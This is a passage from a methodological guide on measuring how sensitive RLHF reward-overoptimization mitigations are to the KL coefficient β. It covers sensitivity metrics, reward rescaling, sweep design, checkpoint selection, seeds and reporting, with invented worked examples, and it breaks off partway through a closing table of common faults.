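A sweep on a small model can expose bugs and rule out values of β that fail badly. It can also provide a starting point for the large run. The stable baseline of Çağatan and Akgün suggests that a safe value may carry over across a sevenfold range of sizes. There is much less reason to expect the best value to do so, and the studies above leave a gap on exactly this point:

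| Study | Policy sizes | β in the comparison | Source of training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B, 6B | 0 | Reward model |
| Çağatan and Akgün | 1B to 6.9B | 0.05 | Reward model |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 0.6B to 8B | 0.02 | Language model as judge |
| Mahadik and colleagues | 0.6B to 14B | 0.01 to 0.04 | Fixed comparisons |
| Spangher and colleagues | 2B | 0.05 to 0.3 | Reward model or rules |

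None of these experiments varies both β and the size of the policy while training against a learned reward model. Ackermann and colleagues, and some others who studied mitigations, searched over β for more than one small policy, but those policies covered only a narrow range of sizes.

The largest policy in the table has 14 billion parameters, and the largest one trained on its own fresh responses has 8 billion. Frontier developers may have run sweeps on larger models internally, but without published results, we don't know whether the best β changes steadily with scale or stays the same when the reward model grows along with the policy. Short runs may not be an adequate substitute for those sweeps, since their agreement with the final ranking was weakest at 14 billion parameters.

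Suppose a transferred β is typically wrong by a factor of two. With the curvatures assumed earlier, the baseline loses about 0.10 and the mitigation 0.02, out of a peak gain of 0.4. The mitigation's flatter curve would then save nearly a fifth of the peak gain on every large run that the developer can't afford to tune. This assumes that the mitigation's own best settings drift no more than β does, which its proponents would have to show at several model sizes.

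## Measures of sensitivity

A sweep over β gives one sensitivity curve for each method on each task. Researchers comparing methods have to reduce those curves to a few numbers, and their choice of numbers can change which method looks more robust.

### Measures for a single task

Three measures can be read off a single curve:

- The near-peak range is the range of β over which the gold score stays within a stated margin of the peak. Its width is a ratio, so a range from 0.01 to 0.1 has a width of a factor of 10, or 2.3 in ln β.
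- The worst loss is the largest drop from the peak at any β within a stated range.
- The failure share is the fraction of configurations that score below a stated threshold, such as the starting model's score.

A fourth option is to average the loss over the whole range. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this for the learning rate in pretraining. They train at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and average how far each final loss is above the best one. If a run ends with a higher loss than the untrained network, they use the untrained network's loss instead, so a run that diverges counts the same as one that learned nothing.

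The table applies these measures to the three invented curves from the discussion of what "robust" means. The plateau method stays near its peak over a wide range but collapses at β = 0.001, while the soft-landing method never falls far. Widths are linearly interpolated between the tested values on a log scale, and the capped average replaces any score below the starting model's with the starting model's score.

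| Measure | Baseline | Plateau method | Soft-landing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-peak range (within 0.1 of the peak) | factor of 3.2 | factor of 33 | factor of 2.2 |
| Worst loss, β from 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Worst loss, β from 0.001 to 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Failure share (below the starting model) | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 0 |
| Average loss, capped | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Average loss, uncapped | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

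A wide near-peak range is evidence that a method tolerates moderate errors in β. A low failure share and a small worst loss over a wide range of β are evidence that it loses less when β is badly wrong. Over a narrow range, the worst loss is closer to a measure of the plateau, so the soft-landing method ranks last for β between 0.01 and 0.1 but first over the full range.

The average mixes the two claims, and here which method scores better depends on the cap. Capping makes sense for a developer who would notice a collapse and go back to the starting model, but the uncapped average is closer to the actual harm if the developer might release the collapsed model.

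A mitigation can also help at only one end of the curve. Wortsman's team tested qk-layernorm, which normalizes two of the inputs to a transformer's attention layers. Up to a critical learning rate, the curves with and without it were indistinguishable. Above that rate, only models with qk-layernorm trained well. A mitigation that only prevented collapse at low β would produce the same pattern, lowering the failure share without changing the peak score.

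### Noise, thresholds and the ends of the range

The worst loss is the gap between the highest and lowest measured scores, and noise inflates it because it tends to raise the highest score and lower the lowest. In the earlier example of seven equally good values of β with 400 labels each, the lowest measured win rate is on average as far below the true rate as the highest is above it, so the worst loss appears to be about 6.8 points when it is really zero.

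A method's best performance is much easier to measure than the setting that achieves it. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) fitted parabolas to pretraining loss using only three of the eight learning rates tested. Compared with the fit to all eight, the estimated best loss was off by 0.03–0.14% and the estimated best learning rate by 3.7–8.1%.

The width of the near-peak range is sensitive to errors in the peak's height, though. For a quadratic curve with curvature c, the range within a margin m of the peak is 2√(2m/c) wide in ln β. With m = 0.05 and c = 0.1, β varies by a factor of 7.4 across the range. If noise makes the measured peak 0.02 too high, only 0.03 of the margin is left and the apparent factor falls to 4.7.

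A sweep also has to extend past both ends of the plateau. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) tested a change to the normalization layers of transformers. Its main comparison extended each method's sweep until the loss got worse on both sides of the best learning rate, and the new design's best rate was four to eight times that of the standard design. In a separate test with a 368-million-parameter model, the new design's loss hardly changed between learning rates of 0.004 and 0.05. A sweep limited to the standard design's good range would have missed much of this plateau.

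The share of configurations that fail depends on what counts as failure. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a threshold by plotting, for every threshold, the share of configurations above it. The paper compares versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm, in about 27,000 training runs. On tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a simulated robot's joints, one version had the largest share at every threshold, so its lead doesn't depend on the definition of failure. If two versions' curves cross, the researcher has to say which threshold matters and why.

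### The sensitivity score for several tasks

A wide plateau on one task doesn't show where the plateau lies on the next. Wortsman's team found that µParam, a way of scaling learning rates with network width, kept the best learning rate stable as models grew but did not make them less sensitive to changes in the learning rate. They comment that lower sensitivity has little practical importance if the best value doesn't move.

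Adkins and colleagues measure whether one configuration works across tasks. They first put the tasks on a common scale. For each task, they find the 5th and 95th percentiles of performance over all the methods and configurations tested, p₅ and p₉₅, and convert a performance p to

(p − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

The sensitivity score Φ is then the difference between two averages:

Φ = (average over tasks of the best score on each task) − (best average score of any single configuration)

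In the first term, the configuration can differ between tasks, while in the second it must be the same for all of them. With only one task, the two terms are equal, so Φ is zero whatever the shape of the curve. A sweep on a single task therefore can't measure this kind of robustness.

Here is an invented example with two tasks and three values of β, using scores that are already normalized:

| β | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
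|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, task A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Baseline, task B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Baseline, average | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Mitigation, task A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Mitigation, task B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mitigation, average | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.6 |

Both methods reach 1.0 on each task when β is tuned separately. The baseline's best single β is 0.03, where it averages 0.75 across the tasks, so its Φ is 0.25. The mitigation averages 0.95 at its best single β, so its Φ is 0.05. For both methods, the best β differs by a factor of three between the tasks, but the mitigation loses less from using one β for both because its curves are flatter between those two values.

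A method can also do well on Φ without being flat. If it scored 0, 1.0 and 0 on both tasks, Φ would be zero, because β = 0.03 gives the top score on both. Such a method would help only a developer who has a reliable default.

The average can conceal an uneven loss. In the example, using the baseline's best fixed β doesn't lower the score on task A but halves it on task B. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, earlier proposed nearly the same measure for standard machine-learning algorithms, which they tested on 38 datasets. They calculate the loss on each dataset separately and suggest looking at the whole distribution as well as the mean. They also measure the tunability of a single hyperparameter, which is the gain from tuning it while the others stay at their defaults. For β, this would show how much of a method's sensitivity a search over β alone could remove.

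Φ tends to be too high for a new task, because the researcher chooses the fixed configuration using results from every task. Kleuker's team therefore also picks the best configuration on all tasks but one and tests it on the one left out. In the example, the baseline would use β = 0.01 on task A and 0.03 on task B and score only 0.35 on average, while the mitigation would score 0.9. In the team's own experiments with continuous actions, the best SAC version kept about 75% of its peak under this test, while PPO lost more than half.

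A developer may only want to know whether a hyperparameter's default is good enough. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren, 2020) defines tuning risk as the loss from leaving a hyperparameter at its default, and uses a non-inferiority test to check whether that loss is smaller than a tolerable margin. Across 59 datasets, some hyperparameters could safely stay at their defaults, and a default sometimes beat a search with few trials.

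### Performance against sensitivity

Adkins's team plots the average per-task peak against Φ on what they call the performance-sensitivity plane. The baseline is at the center, and a line with a slope of one runs through it. A method above and to the left of the baseline performs better and is less sensitive.

Subtracting Φ from the average peak gives the score of the best single configuration, so methods on the diagonal match the baseline when each uses one configuration for all tasks. Methods above the diagonal beat the baseline under that condition, even if they are more sensitive. A mitigation with the same average peak as the baseline is therefore above the diagonal if it is less sensitive.

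The researchers' second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of hyperparameters that need separate tuning on each task to reach 95% of the average per-task peak. The others stay at the values of the best single configuration. In the two-task example, it is 1 for the baseline and 0 for the mitigation. But the mitigation's fixed score of 0.95 is exactly at the threshold, so a little noise could change the result.

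This measure is better than counting settings because it leaves out those that hardly matter. It can also show that a setting other than β matters most. For ACT, an algorithm that imitates recorded behavior, the learning rate was the most important hyperparameter overall (Omi et al.). On some tasks, though, the action horizon (the number of future actions the policy predicts at once) mattered most. A developer who tuned only the learning rate on those tasks would have missed the main source of variation.

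### Did normalization make PPO easier to tune?

Adkins's team used both measures to test whether six forms of normalization make PPO less sensitive, as earlier work had suggested for some of them. They varied four hyperparameters over five values each, which gives 625 configurations, and trained each configuration 200 times on each of five simulated robots. Across plain PPO and the six normalized versions, that came to more than 4.3 million runs.

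None of the six methods both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of normalizing the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average) raised both performance and sensitivity. The gain in performance was larger than the rise in sensitivity for one of the three and smaller for the other two. Compressing the value network's targets lowered performance and may have slightly raised sensitivity. Normalizing the policy's inputs may have slightly lowered sensitivity, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

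Two methods with similar sensitivity could also differ in how many hyperparameters had to be tuned. Two of the advantage normalizations were in the same region of the plane, but one did better than the other when only a few were tuned for each task.

The result is a reason for caution about claims that a method is easier to tune, although it comes from simulated robots and not language models. Two choices in the experiment would also cause problems in a study of overoptimization. First, the researchers dropped configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs, and for the rest they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. A study of β that dropped collapsed runs would remove the failures that a mitigation is supposed to prevent. Second, they averaged performance over all of training, which would give partial credit to a policy that improved and then collapsed.

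### Retention in the AlgoPerf results

AlgoPerf, the optimizer benchmark by Kasimbeg and colleagues, is a newer example with more measures. In their sweep of four optimizers, the score on a task is the time budget divided by the time needed to reach a target, so a score of 1 means training used the whole budget. If a run missed the target, they extrapolated its training curve up to twice the budget and scored the run zero if the curve still fell short.

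Retention is the score of the best single configuration divided by the average score when each task is tuned separately. A configuration fails if its average over the nine tasks is 0.20 or less.

| | DiLoCo | NAdamW | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for each task | 1.279 | 1.509 | 1.973 | 1.403 |
| Best single configuration | 0.786 | 0.989 | 0.927 | 0.583 |
| Difference | 0.493 | 0.520 | 1.046 | 0.820 |
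| Retention | 61.4% | 65.5% | 47.0% | 41.5% |
| Median configuration | 0.427 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 |
| Failure share | 1% | 70% | 71% | 85% |

The difference in the third row corresponds to Φ without the percentile normalization. DiLoCo is the least sensitive by this measure, but NAdamW is the least sensitive by retention. Kleuker's team prefers to divide by the peak because the plain difference makes methods with low peaks look less sensitive. In their own results, the best SAC version lost 14% of its peak, standard SAC 18% and PPO 38%. When two methods have equal peaks, the difference and the ratio always rank them the same way.

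DiLoCo led at budgets of up to five trials because only a small share of its runs failed. Muon and NAdamW overtook it at larger budgets, while AdEMAMix needed a much larger budget to get near its best configuration.

Part of DiLoCo's advantage comes from the search ranges. Its learning rate varied only from 0.0003 to 0.001, a factor of about 3, while NAdamW's varied by a factor of 500, Muon's by 1,000 and AdEMAMix's by 10,000. DiLoCo's other ranges were narrow too, so choosing the ranges had in effect done part of its tuning in advance. Its 1% failure share shows that almost any configuration in a well-chosen region works, but doesn't show that DiLoCo tolerates settings outside that region. A DiLoCo entry also came last of 13 on the benchmark's main leaderboard, where each entry uses one configuration for all tasks.

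### The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark

If the main interest is in how well one fixed configuration does, a researcher can measure that score directly. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, do so in four steps:

1. Run every configuration a few times on every task.
2. Convert each result to the share of all results on that task that it beats.
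3. Choose the configuration with the highest average over the tasks.
4. Run that configuration many more times and report the new results.

The last step prevents lucky runs in the sweep from inflating the reported score. It also concentrates the expensive measurement on one configuration per method, which would suit a study that pays for human labels.

The researchers tested the procedure on four algorithms and six simple tasks, treating the results of 250 runs per configuration as the ground truth. With three runs per configuration in the first step, the overall ranking of the algorithms was correct in all 10,000 simulated studies. When they instead tuned separately on each task with three runs, the ranking on a task was wrong between 7% and 54% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the procedure, because an overall ranking is easier to get right than six separate ones.

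Using one configuration for all tasks sometimes lowered the score by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a shared configuration, one algorithm that had looked reliable when tuned separately for each task did worse than random actions on two tasks. Choosing the configuration on only two of the six tasks made the final rankings very unstable, even with 100 runs per configuration. A study of overoptimization with two or three tasks could have the same problem.

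### From optimizers to reward overoptimization

These measures can be computed for any score and any hyperparameter. Setting β too low is like setting a learning rate too high, in that performance can drop suddenly once the setting passes a certain point. But there are several differences.

The burden of tuning a hyperparameter depends partly on how easily the developer can recognize a failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists an instant or total crash as the typical sign of a bad configuration. A β that is too low doesn't cause such a crash, so the developer needs gold judgements to detect the problem. A 70% failure share is therefore a much bigger burden for β than for a learning rate, because many runs with a bad learning rate fail visibly.

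KL distance is not a reliable substitute for those judgements, because the models Çağatan and Akgün trained differed in how much distance they could tolerate.

β also changes the training objective, whereas the learning rate mainly changes how training optimizes it. The best β therefore also depends on how flawed the reward model is. Optimizer benchmarks have no equivalent of reward model flaws, so a set of tasks for testing mitigations should include reward models of different quality.

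Setting β too high also causes a different kind of failure from setting it too low. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raising β kept the policy closer to the starting model but reduced exploration. When β is too high, the run achieves little, but the model is still usable. That run would count as a success if the failure share included only scores below the starting model, so researchers should also report the share of configurations that achieve, say, half of the peak gain.

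### Making a method look robust

All of these measures depend on choices that a researcher can make in a method's favor, deliberately or not:

| Measure | Ways to improve it without improving the method |
|---|---|
| Near-peak range | Allow a larger margin, or redefine the hyperparameter |
| Worst loss | State a narrower range |
| Failure share | Search only near a known good configuration, or drop diverged runs |
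| Average loss | Search a narrower range than for the rival method |
| Sensitivity score | Add easy tasks, or leave out values of β that suit only some tasks |
| Retention | Tune less thoroughly for each task, which lowers the peak |
| Effective dimensionality | Lower the 95% threshold, or tie two settings together |
| Cross-environment benchmark | Choose tasks that resemble one another |

Adkins's team warns that easy tasks can lower Φ. If the two-task example had two more tasks on which every configuration scored 1.0, the baseline's Φ would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 with no change in the method. Percentile normalization partly prevents this by stretching small differences on an easy task to the full scale, but it shrinks ordinary differences on a task with severe collapses. If scores there run from −2 to 1, an ordinary loss of 0.3 counts as only 0.1.

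Leaving out values of β can have an even larger effect. Without β = 0.01 in the example, the baseline's best value is 0.03 on both tasks, so its Φ is zero and its retention is 100%. But its average peak score falls from 1.0 to 0.75, so neither measure means much unless the peak score is reported with it.

Redefining a hyperparameter can make a plateau look wider. Suppose the developer chooses a number x and the method sets β = √x. A near-peak range that spans a factor of 10 in β then spans a factor of 100 in x. Multiplying β by a constant, as rescaling the reward effectively does, only shifts the curve and leaves that factor unchanged.

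*Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) tries to correct for the width of the search by dividing the average excess loss over the best configuration by the log-width of the range. This correction is only partial if the curve is quadratic, because doubling the log-width around the optimum quadruples the average excess loss, so the corrected measure still doubles. It is safer to search ranges of equal log-width for both methods.

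Measuring sensitivity also requires choosing where to center each range. Kleuker's team centered theirs on a configuration tuned for standard SAC, which disadvantaged their new versions, and they warn that another center could change the ranking. Wortsman's team recommends moving the range when the best learning rate moves. The right choice depends on what the developer will do. If the developer will add a mitigation to an existing recipe and keep the old β, the ranges for both methods should be centered on the baseline's usual value. If the developer will start from each method's published default, each range should be centered on that default. Centering each range on the best value found in the sweep assumes that the developer already knows roughly where that value is.

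## Running and reporting the comparison

Before computing any of these measures, a researcher has to decide what β means for each method, which values to try, how long to train and which labels to use. Any of these choices can create or hide a difference in robustness.

### The units of β

The best policy for a reward r is π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. If a method multiplies every reward by a constant k, the exponent becomes k·r/β, which equals r/(β/k). Training on k·r with coefficient β therefore has the same solution as training on r with coefficient β/k.

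The two runs also optimize the same objective, up to a factor of k, before they converge, because k·E[r] − β·KL equals k · (E[r] − (β/k)·KL). Their gradients differ only by that factor, which AdamW largely cancels by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients.

Take a sham mitigation that only divides the rewards by 10. Its curve has the same shape as the baseline's but lies a factor of 10 lower in β (invented gains over the starting model):

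| β | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sham mitigation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At β = 0.01, the sham scores 1.0 and the baseline scores 0.2. The sham's worst loss in the whole table is 0.9, compared with 3.0 for the baseline, because the sham would only collapse at values of β that nobody tested. But both methods stay within 0.2 of their peak over a tenfold range of β, so neither is easier to tune.

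GRPO also rescales rewards, dividing them by their standard deviation s. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a change in the regularization coefficient. The paper gives the new coefficient as β/s, but with k = 1/s the formula above gives β·s. GRPO computes s separately for each prompt, so the effective β varies between prompts and the curve may change shape as well as position. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant without this normalization.

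Reference resets are a less obvious case. If each round of training runs to completion, the first ends at π₀ · exp(r/β) and the second, which starts from there, ends at π₀ · exp(2r/β), up to normalization. After i rounds, the policy is the same as a single round with β/i would produce. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tested whether a plain run with a smaller β could match the resets, and none of the values they tried did. Any mitigation that changes the scale of the reward needs this control.

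Values of β are not comparable between loss functions either. *Olmo 3* uses β = 5 in a DPO loss with length normalization like SimPO's, which for 500-token responses is like β = 0.01 in ordinary DPO. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses 0.1 for DPO and 10 for SimPO. It also uses 0.1 for IPO, another preference loss, to match DPO because the IPO paper has no recipe for language models, but the same β does not make the two losses equally strict.

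One remedy is to extend both sweeps until each curve falls on both sides of its peak, and then compare widths. The other is to plot the gold score against the measured KL, with one point per run. Rescaling the reward only moves the points along the curve, so the sham mitigation's points would fall exactly on the baseline's curve.

The vertical axis of that plot must be the gold score, not the proxy reward. The algorithm in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* only matched PPO on proxy reward at a given KL, but a language model judge preferred its responses at every KL coefficient tested. That comparison used only 32 prompts per coefficient. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also infers that policies at the same KL can differ, because Gao and colleagues found that runs with a KL penalty earned more proxy reward at a given KL than runs without one.

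The plot against β is still needed alongside the KL plot, because developers set β rather than the KL unless they use a target-KL controller. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes such controllers as a common choice.

### The range of the sweep

A sweep needs one range for finding the best value and another for computing the worst loss. The researcher can extend the first range after seeing the results, and should if the best value is at an edge. The second range should reflect how far off a developer's chosen value might plausibly be, and the researcher should write it down before training.

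Published tuning grids give some idea of that error. For DPO, *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) searched from 0.01 to 0.5. A developer who chose the geometric middle of the wider range, about 0.07, could be too high or too low by a factor of about 7.

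With a learned reward model, the range of β should be expressed in units of s, the standard deviation of the starting model's rewards. In the earlier worked model, β/s from 0.07 to 0.7 covers KL distances from about 100 nats down to 1. Each method's range should be based on its own s, which would remove the sham mitigation's advantage.

A run at β = 0 is also worth including because zero is the only value of β that rescaling can't change. The starting model can stand in for a very large β and needs no training.

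*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests spacing hyperparameter values by powers of two and adding more wherever the score changes sharply. With too few values, a method can look sensitive because the sweep skipped most of the values that work well. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried only 0.01 and 0.1 for β in its standard objectives. Two values may be enough to pick a reasonable setting, but the better one is always at an edge of the search range, and the shape of the curve remains unknown.

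### Equal search budgets

The guide recommends, at a minimum, testing the same number of configurations for every method. If a mitigation is tested with seven values of β and two of λ, for 14 configurations in total, the baseline should also get 14. Seven more values of β would help the baseline very little, so the researcher could use those runs to tune the learning rate. *Mitigating Mismatch* names the learning rate and β as the most sensitive settings.

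Methods that adjust β automatically have their own settings, which also need to be counted. *Intrinsic Mutual Information* describes two such versions of DPO. β-DPO has a parameter for filtering out unusual preference pairs, and ε-DPO has one that controls how far β can move.

A staged search needs fewer runs than a full grid. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) first tuned β or SimPO's margin γ at a fixed learning rate and then tuned the learning rate, for both the baselines and its own method. With five values of β and four learning rates, this takes about nine runs instead of 20. A staged search can miss the best combination if the right β depends on the learning rate, as Spangher and colleagues suspect.

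Extra tuning stages can also make the budgets unequal. In a final stage, *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* tested 11 values of its own method's extra setting and six of SimPO's, while DPO had no extra setting to tune.

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials does not guarantee a fair comparison because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, people have had years to learn good search ranges for popular methods. They also explain that if the method tuned less wins, tuning it more would not reverse the result, but if the method tuned more wins, the extra tuning could be the reason. By the same logic, if a mitigation tuned for five trials ties with a baseline tuned for 20, the mitigation is probably easier to tune, whereas a tie after 20 trials each is no evidence of that.

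The developers of a mitigation also know it much better than they know the baseline. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends extra effort on the baseline for this reason. It notes that one good configuration can prove that a new method works, but proving that the baseline fails takes a thorough search. A robustness claim needs a thorough search of both, because one good configuration can't show that a method is insensitive to its hyperparameters.

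### An optimizer benchmark as a model

Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, provide a good example to copy. They compared seven optimizers on four tasks with diffusion models, which generate text or images by gradually removing noise:

1. Each optimizer got the same number of trials on a task, 100 on two of the tasks and 50 on the other two. Each trial lasted a fifth of a full run.
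2. When a selected value was at the edge of its grid, they widened the grid and searched again.
3. They retrained each winning configuration at full length with three seeds and reported the final score, not the best score during training.
4. They compared each optimizer with AdamW seed by seed.
5. They published the grids, the exceptions to the common grids and the total compute, about 1,400 GPU-hours.

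They also list ten selected values that remained at an edge of the search grid. In three of these cases they had widened the grid but never searched the wider version, and they warn that the results may understate how well the affected optimizers perform. On two of the four tasks, no rival clearly beat AdamW once it was tuned as carefully as they were.

A study of β would need to change some of this. Every run should go to full length, because short trials can miss a collapse that comes late in training. Bolatov and colleagues used a search algorithm that learns from earlier trials. It finds good settings efficiently, but the tuning curve assumes independent draws, so random search or a fixed grid is better. The researcher should also publish every configuration, since the best ones alone don't show how sensitive the results are to the settings.

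### When to stop a run

The rule for choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) can change the result more than the choice of β. Suppose the researcher scores many checkpoints and keeps the one with the best gold score. A run with a low β passes the peak on its way to collapse, so the researcher simply picks the checkpoint at the peak. In the earlier model, which uses the formula of Gao and colleagues, the baseline's share of the peak gain becomes:

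| β compared with its best value | Final checkpoint | Best checkpoint by gold score |
|---|---|---|
| One third | −30% | 100% |
| Half | 61% | 100% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 85% | 85% |
| Triple | 70% | 70% |

Using gold scores to pick each run's best checkpoint removes the collapse, along with most of the advantage a mitigation could have at low β. This comparison suits a developer who can afford gold labels for every checkpoint, but not one who trains for a fixed time and uses the last checkpoint.

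Reporting only the most accurate checkpoint could hide a large drop in accuracy during training. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a language model as judge. Without regularization, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. If the starting model counts as a checkpoint, the most accurate checkpoint would still score at least 37.5%.

The effect is smaller in training that rarely collapses. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and scored the same runs under several rules. Picking the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed budget raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. The main results held, but the order reversed in several comparisons where the gap was less than a point.

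Final checkpoints can also mislead, since a method that learns slowly may look robust if the run ends before it overoptimizes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that shorter runs have dramatically changed the ranking of algorithms on Atari games. Plotting the gold score throughout training helps, as does continuing some runs well past the usual length.

The researcher can also choose checkpoints by a rule that needs no gold labels. *PragReST* (2026) chose them by the training reward on held-out examples. This guards against memorizing the training prompts, but a learned reward model would make the same errors on held-out prompts and could favor an overoptimized checkpoint. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead averages recent training rewards on the samples with the greatest uncertainty. It reports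 results as good as or better than those from selection with validation data. The score still consists of training rewards, so the method would need a separate test with flawed reward models.

### Seeds and new reward models

Whether a run collapses can depend on chance. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), a study of agents that learn a model of their environment, five of eight runs that differed only in their seed collapsed. The validation loss kept improving throughout. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another.

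If no run collapses, the true collapse rate can still be high. The 95% upper limit after n independent runs without a collapse is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Runs without a collapse | Collapse rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

Few studies have enough compute for 30 runs at every β. Extra seeds are most useful at the low end of the range, where the methods are most likely to differ.

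Rerunning the policy with a new seed doesn't test a new reward model. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points between reward models and 1 point between policy seeds (invented numbers). The average of nine runs then has a standard error of 2.0 points if all nine use the same reward model, 1.2 if they are split evenly among three, and 0.7 if each uses a different one.

Ackermann and colleagues repeated their entire pipeline twice for one model size, including fine-tuning the starting model, training the reward model and tuning each method. The gradient penalty did clearly better with weaker reward models, but reference resets did slightly better with the strongest one. They could not have found this by running more policy seeds with a single reward model.

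Both methods should use the same starting models, reward models, prompts and seeds, so that the researcher can compare them pair by pair. On one of Bolatov and colleagues' tasks, the optimizer Muon beat AdamW by only 0.003 in perplexity (a measure of prediction error), while each optimizer's perplexity varied by about 0.014 between seeds. Changing the seed affected both optimizers similarly, so the average paired difference was still 2.4 times its standard error. They call this a marginal case. Their threshold of two standard errors is lenient with three seeds, because chance alone would exceed it 18% of the time if the paired differences are normally distributed. A 5% test would require 4.3 standard errors.

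### Labels for choosing and labels for grading

The researcher should divide the evaluation prompts into two sets before training, one for choosing and one for grading. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) did this for checkpoints, comparing six on a development set and fixing the choice before scoring the final set.

In a sensitivity study, the researcher has to choose both the best and the worst β, and noise exaggerates the gap between them. The researcher can choose both values with the first set of labels, measure the gap with the second, and use both sets for every other point on the curve.

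Signals that are easier to obtain, such as validation loss, are poor substitutes for the first set. Mahadik and colleagues found that the DPO settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to the settings that did best on benchmarks.

Fresh labels correct the score of the chosen configuration but don't account for the possibility that a different one was best. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a bootstrap to include this uncertainty. For each configuration, the researcher redraws the runs at random with replacement, then finds the highest average across configurations, and repeats this many times. The spread of those maxima is useful, but their average is still too high because the same runs are used to choose the best configuration and to score it. The reported peak should therefore come from the fresh labels.

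A modest study could compare two methods at seven values of β, each double the last, with three reward models, for a total of 42 runs. At the earlier figure of four GPU-hours per run, the study would take 168 GPU-hours. Each run would use 400 labels for choosing and 400 for grading, or 33,600 labels in all. Each method would then have 1,200 grading labels at each β across the three reward models, enough to measure a difference in win rate to within about 4 points.

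### What to report

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the search bounds. For a robustness claim, those last two matter most. A full report would include:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Starting models, reward models, datasets, and the standard deviation of the rewards |
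| Sensitivity curves | Gold score and measured KL at every β for both methods, including failed runs |
| Tuning curve | Expected best score by number of trials, with a confidence band and the search ranges |
| Peak | Difference between the methods on the grading labels, with an interval |
| Worst loss | Largest drop within the range fixed in advance, and the number of collapsed runs |
| Stopping rule | Scores for the final checkpoint and for any selected one |
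| Gold labels | Numbers used for choosing and for grading |
| Compute | GPU-hours for all runs, including discarded ones and any extra reward models |

### Wording the claim

Suppose the 42-run study finds a small difference at the peak and fewer collapses with the mitigation. The data could support a statement like this one (all numbers invented):

> On one summarization task with 1-billion-parameter policies, the mitigation's peak win rate was 0.5 points above the baseline's (95% interval: −3.5 to 4.5). For β from 0.01 to 0.64, a range we fixed before training, win rate fell at most 16 points below its peak for the baseline and 5 for the mitigation. Six of 21 baseline runs ended below the starting model, compared with none of 21 runs with the mitigation. We kept λ at its published default.

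They would not support this one:

> The mitigation matches the baseline and removes the need to tune the KL coefficient.

The interval includes a deficit of 3.5 points, so the study hasn't established a match. To claim one, the researcher should state the largest difference that would not matter and show that the whole interval lies within that margin. A loss of 5 points is a reason to keep tuning. A result on one task is no evidence about others. If the default λ came from experiments on the same task, the mitigation had already received some tuning.

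The difference in collapses is better supported. With 21 runs each, six collapses against none gives a p-value of about 0.02 in Fisher's exact test, while four against none would give about 0.11. These p-values are rough because runs that share a reward model are not fully independent.

### Common faults

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem of an untuned baseline with a simulated lunar lander. A new algorithm appeared much better than DQN, an older algorithm, when DQN used default settings from another environment. Retuning DQN for the lander improved it greatly and removed the new algorithm's apparent advantage.

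A reader can often spot this and similar faults in a paper's figures and tables:

| Fault | How it shows | Which method it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Unswept baseline | One β for the baseline, often copied from another paper | The mitigation |
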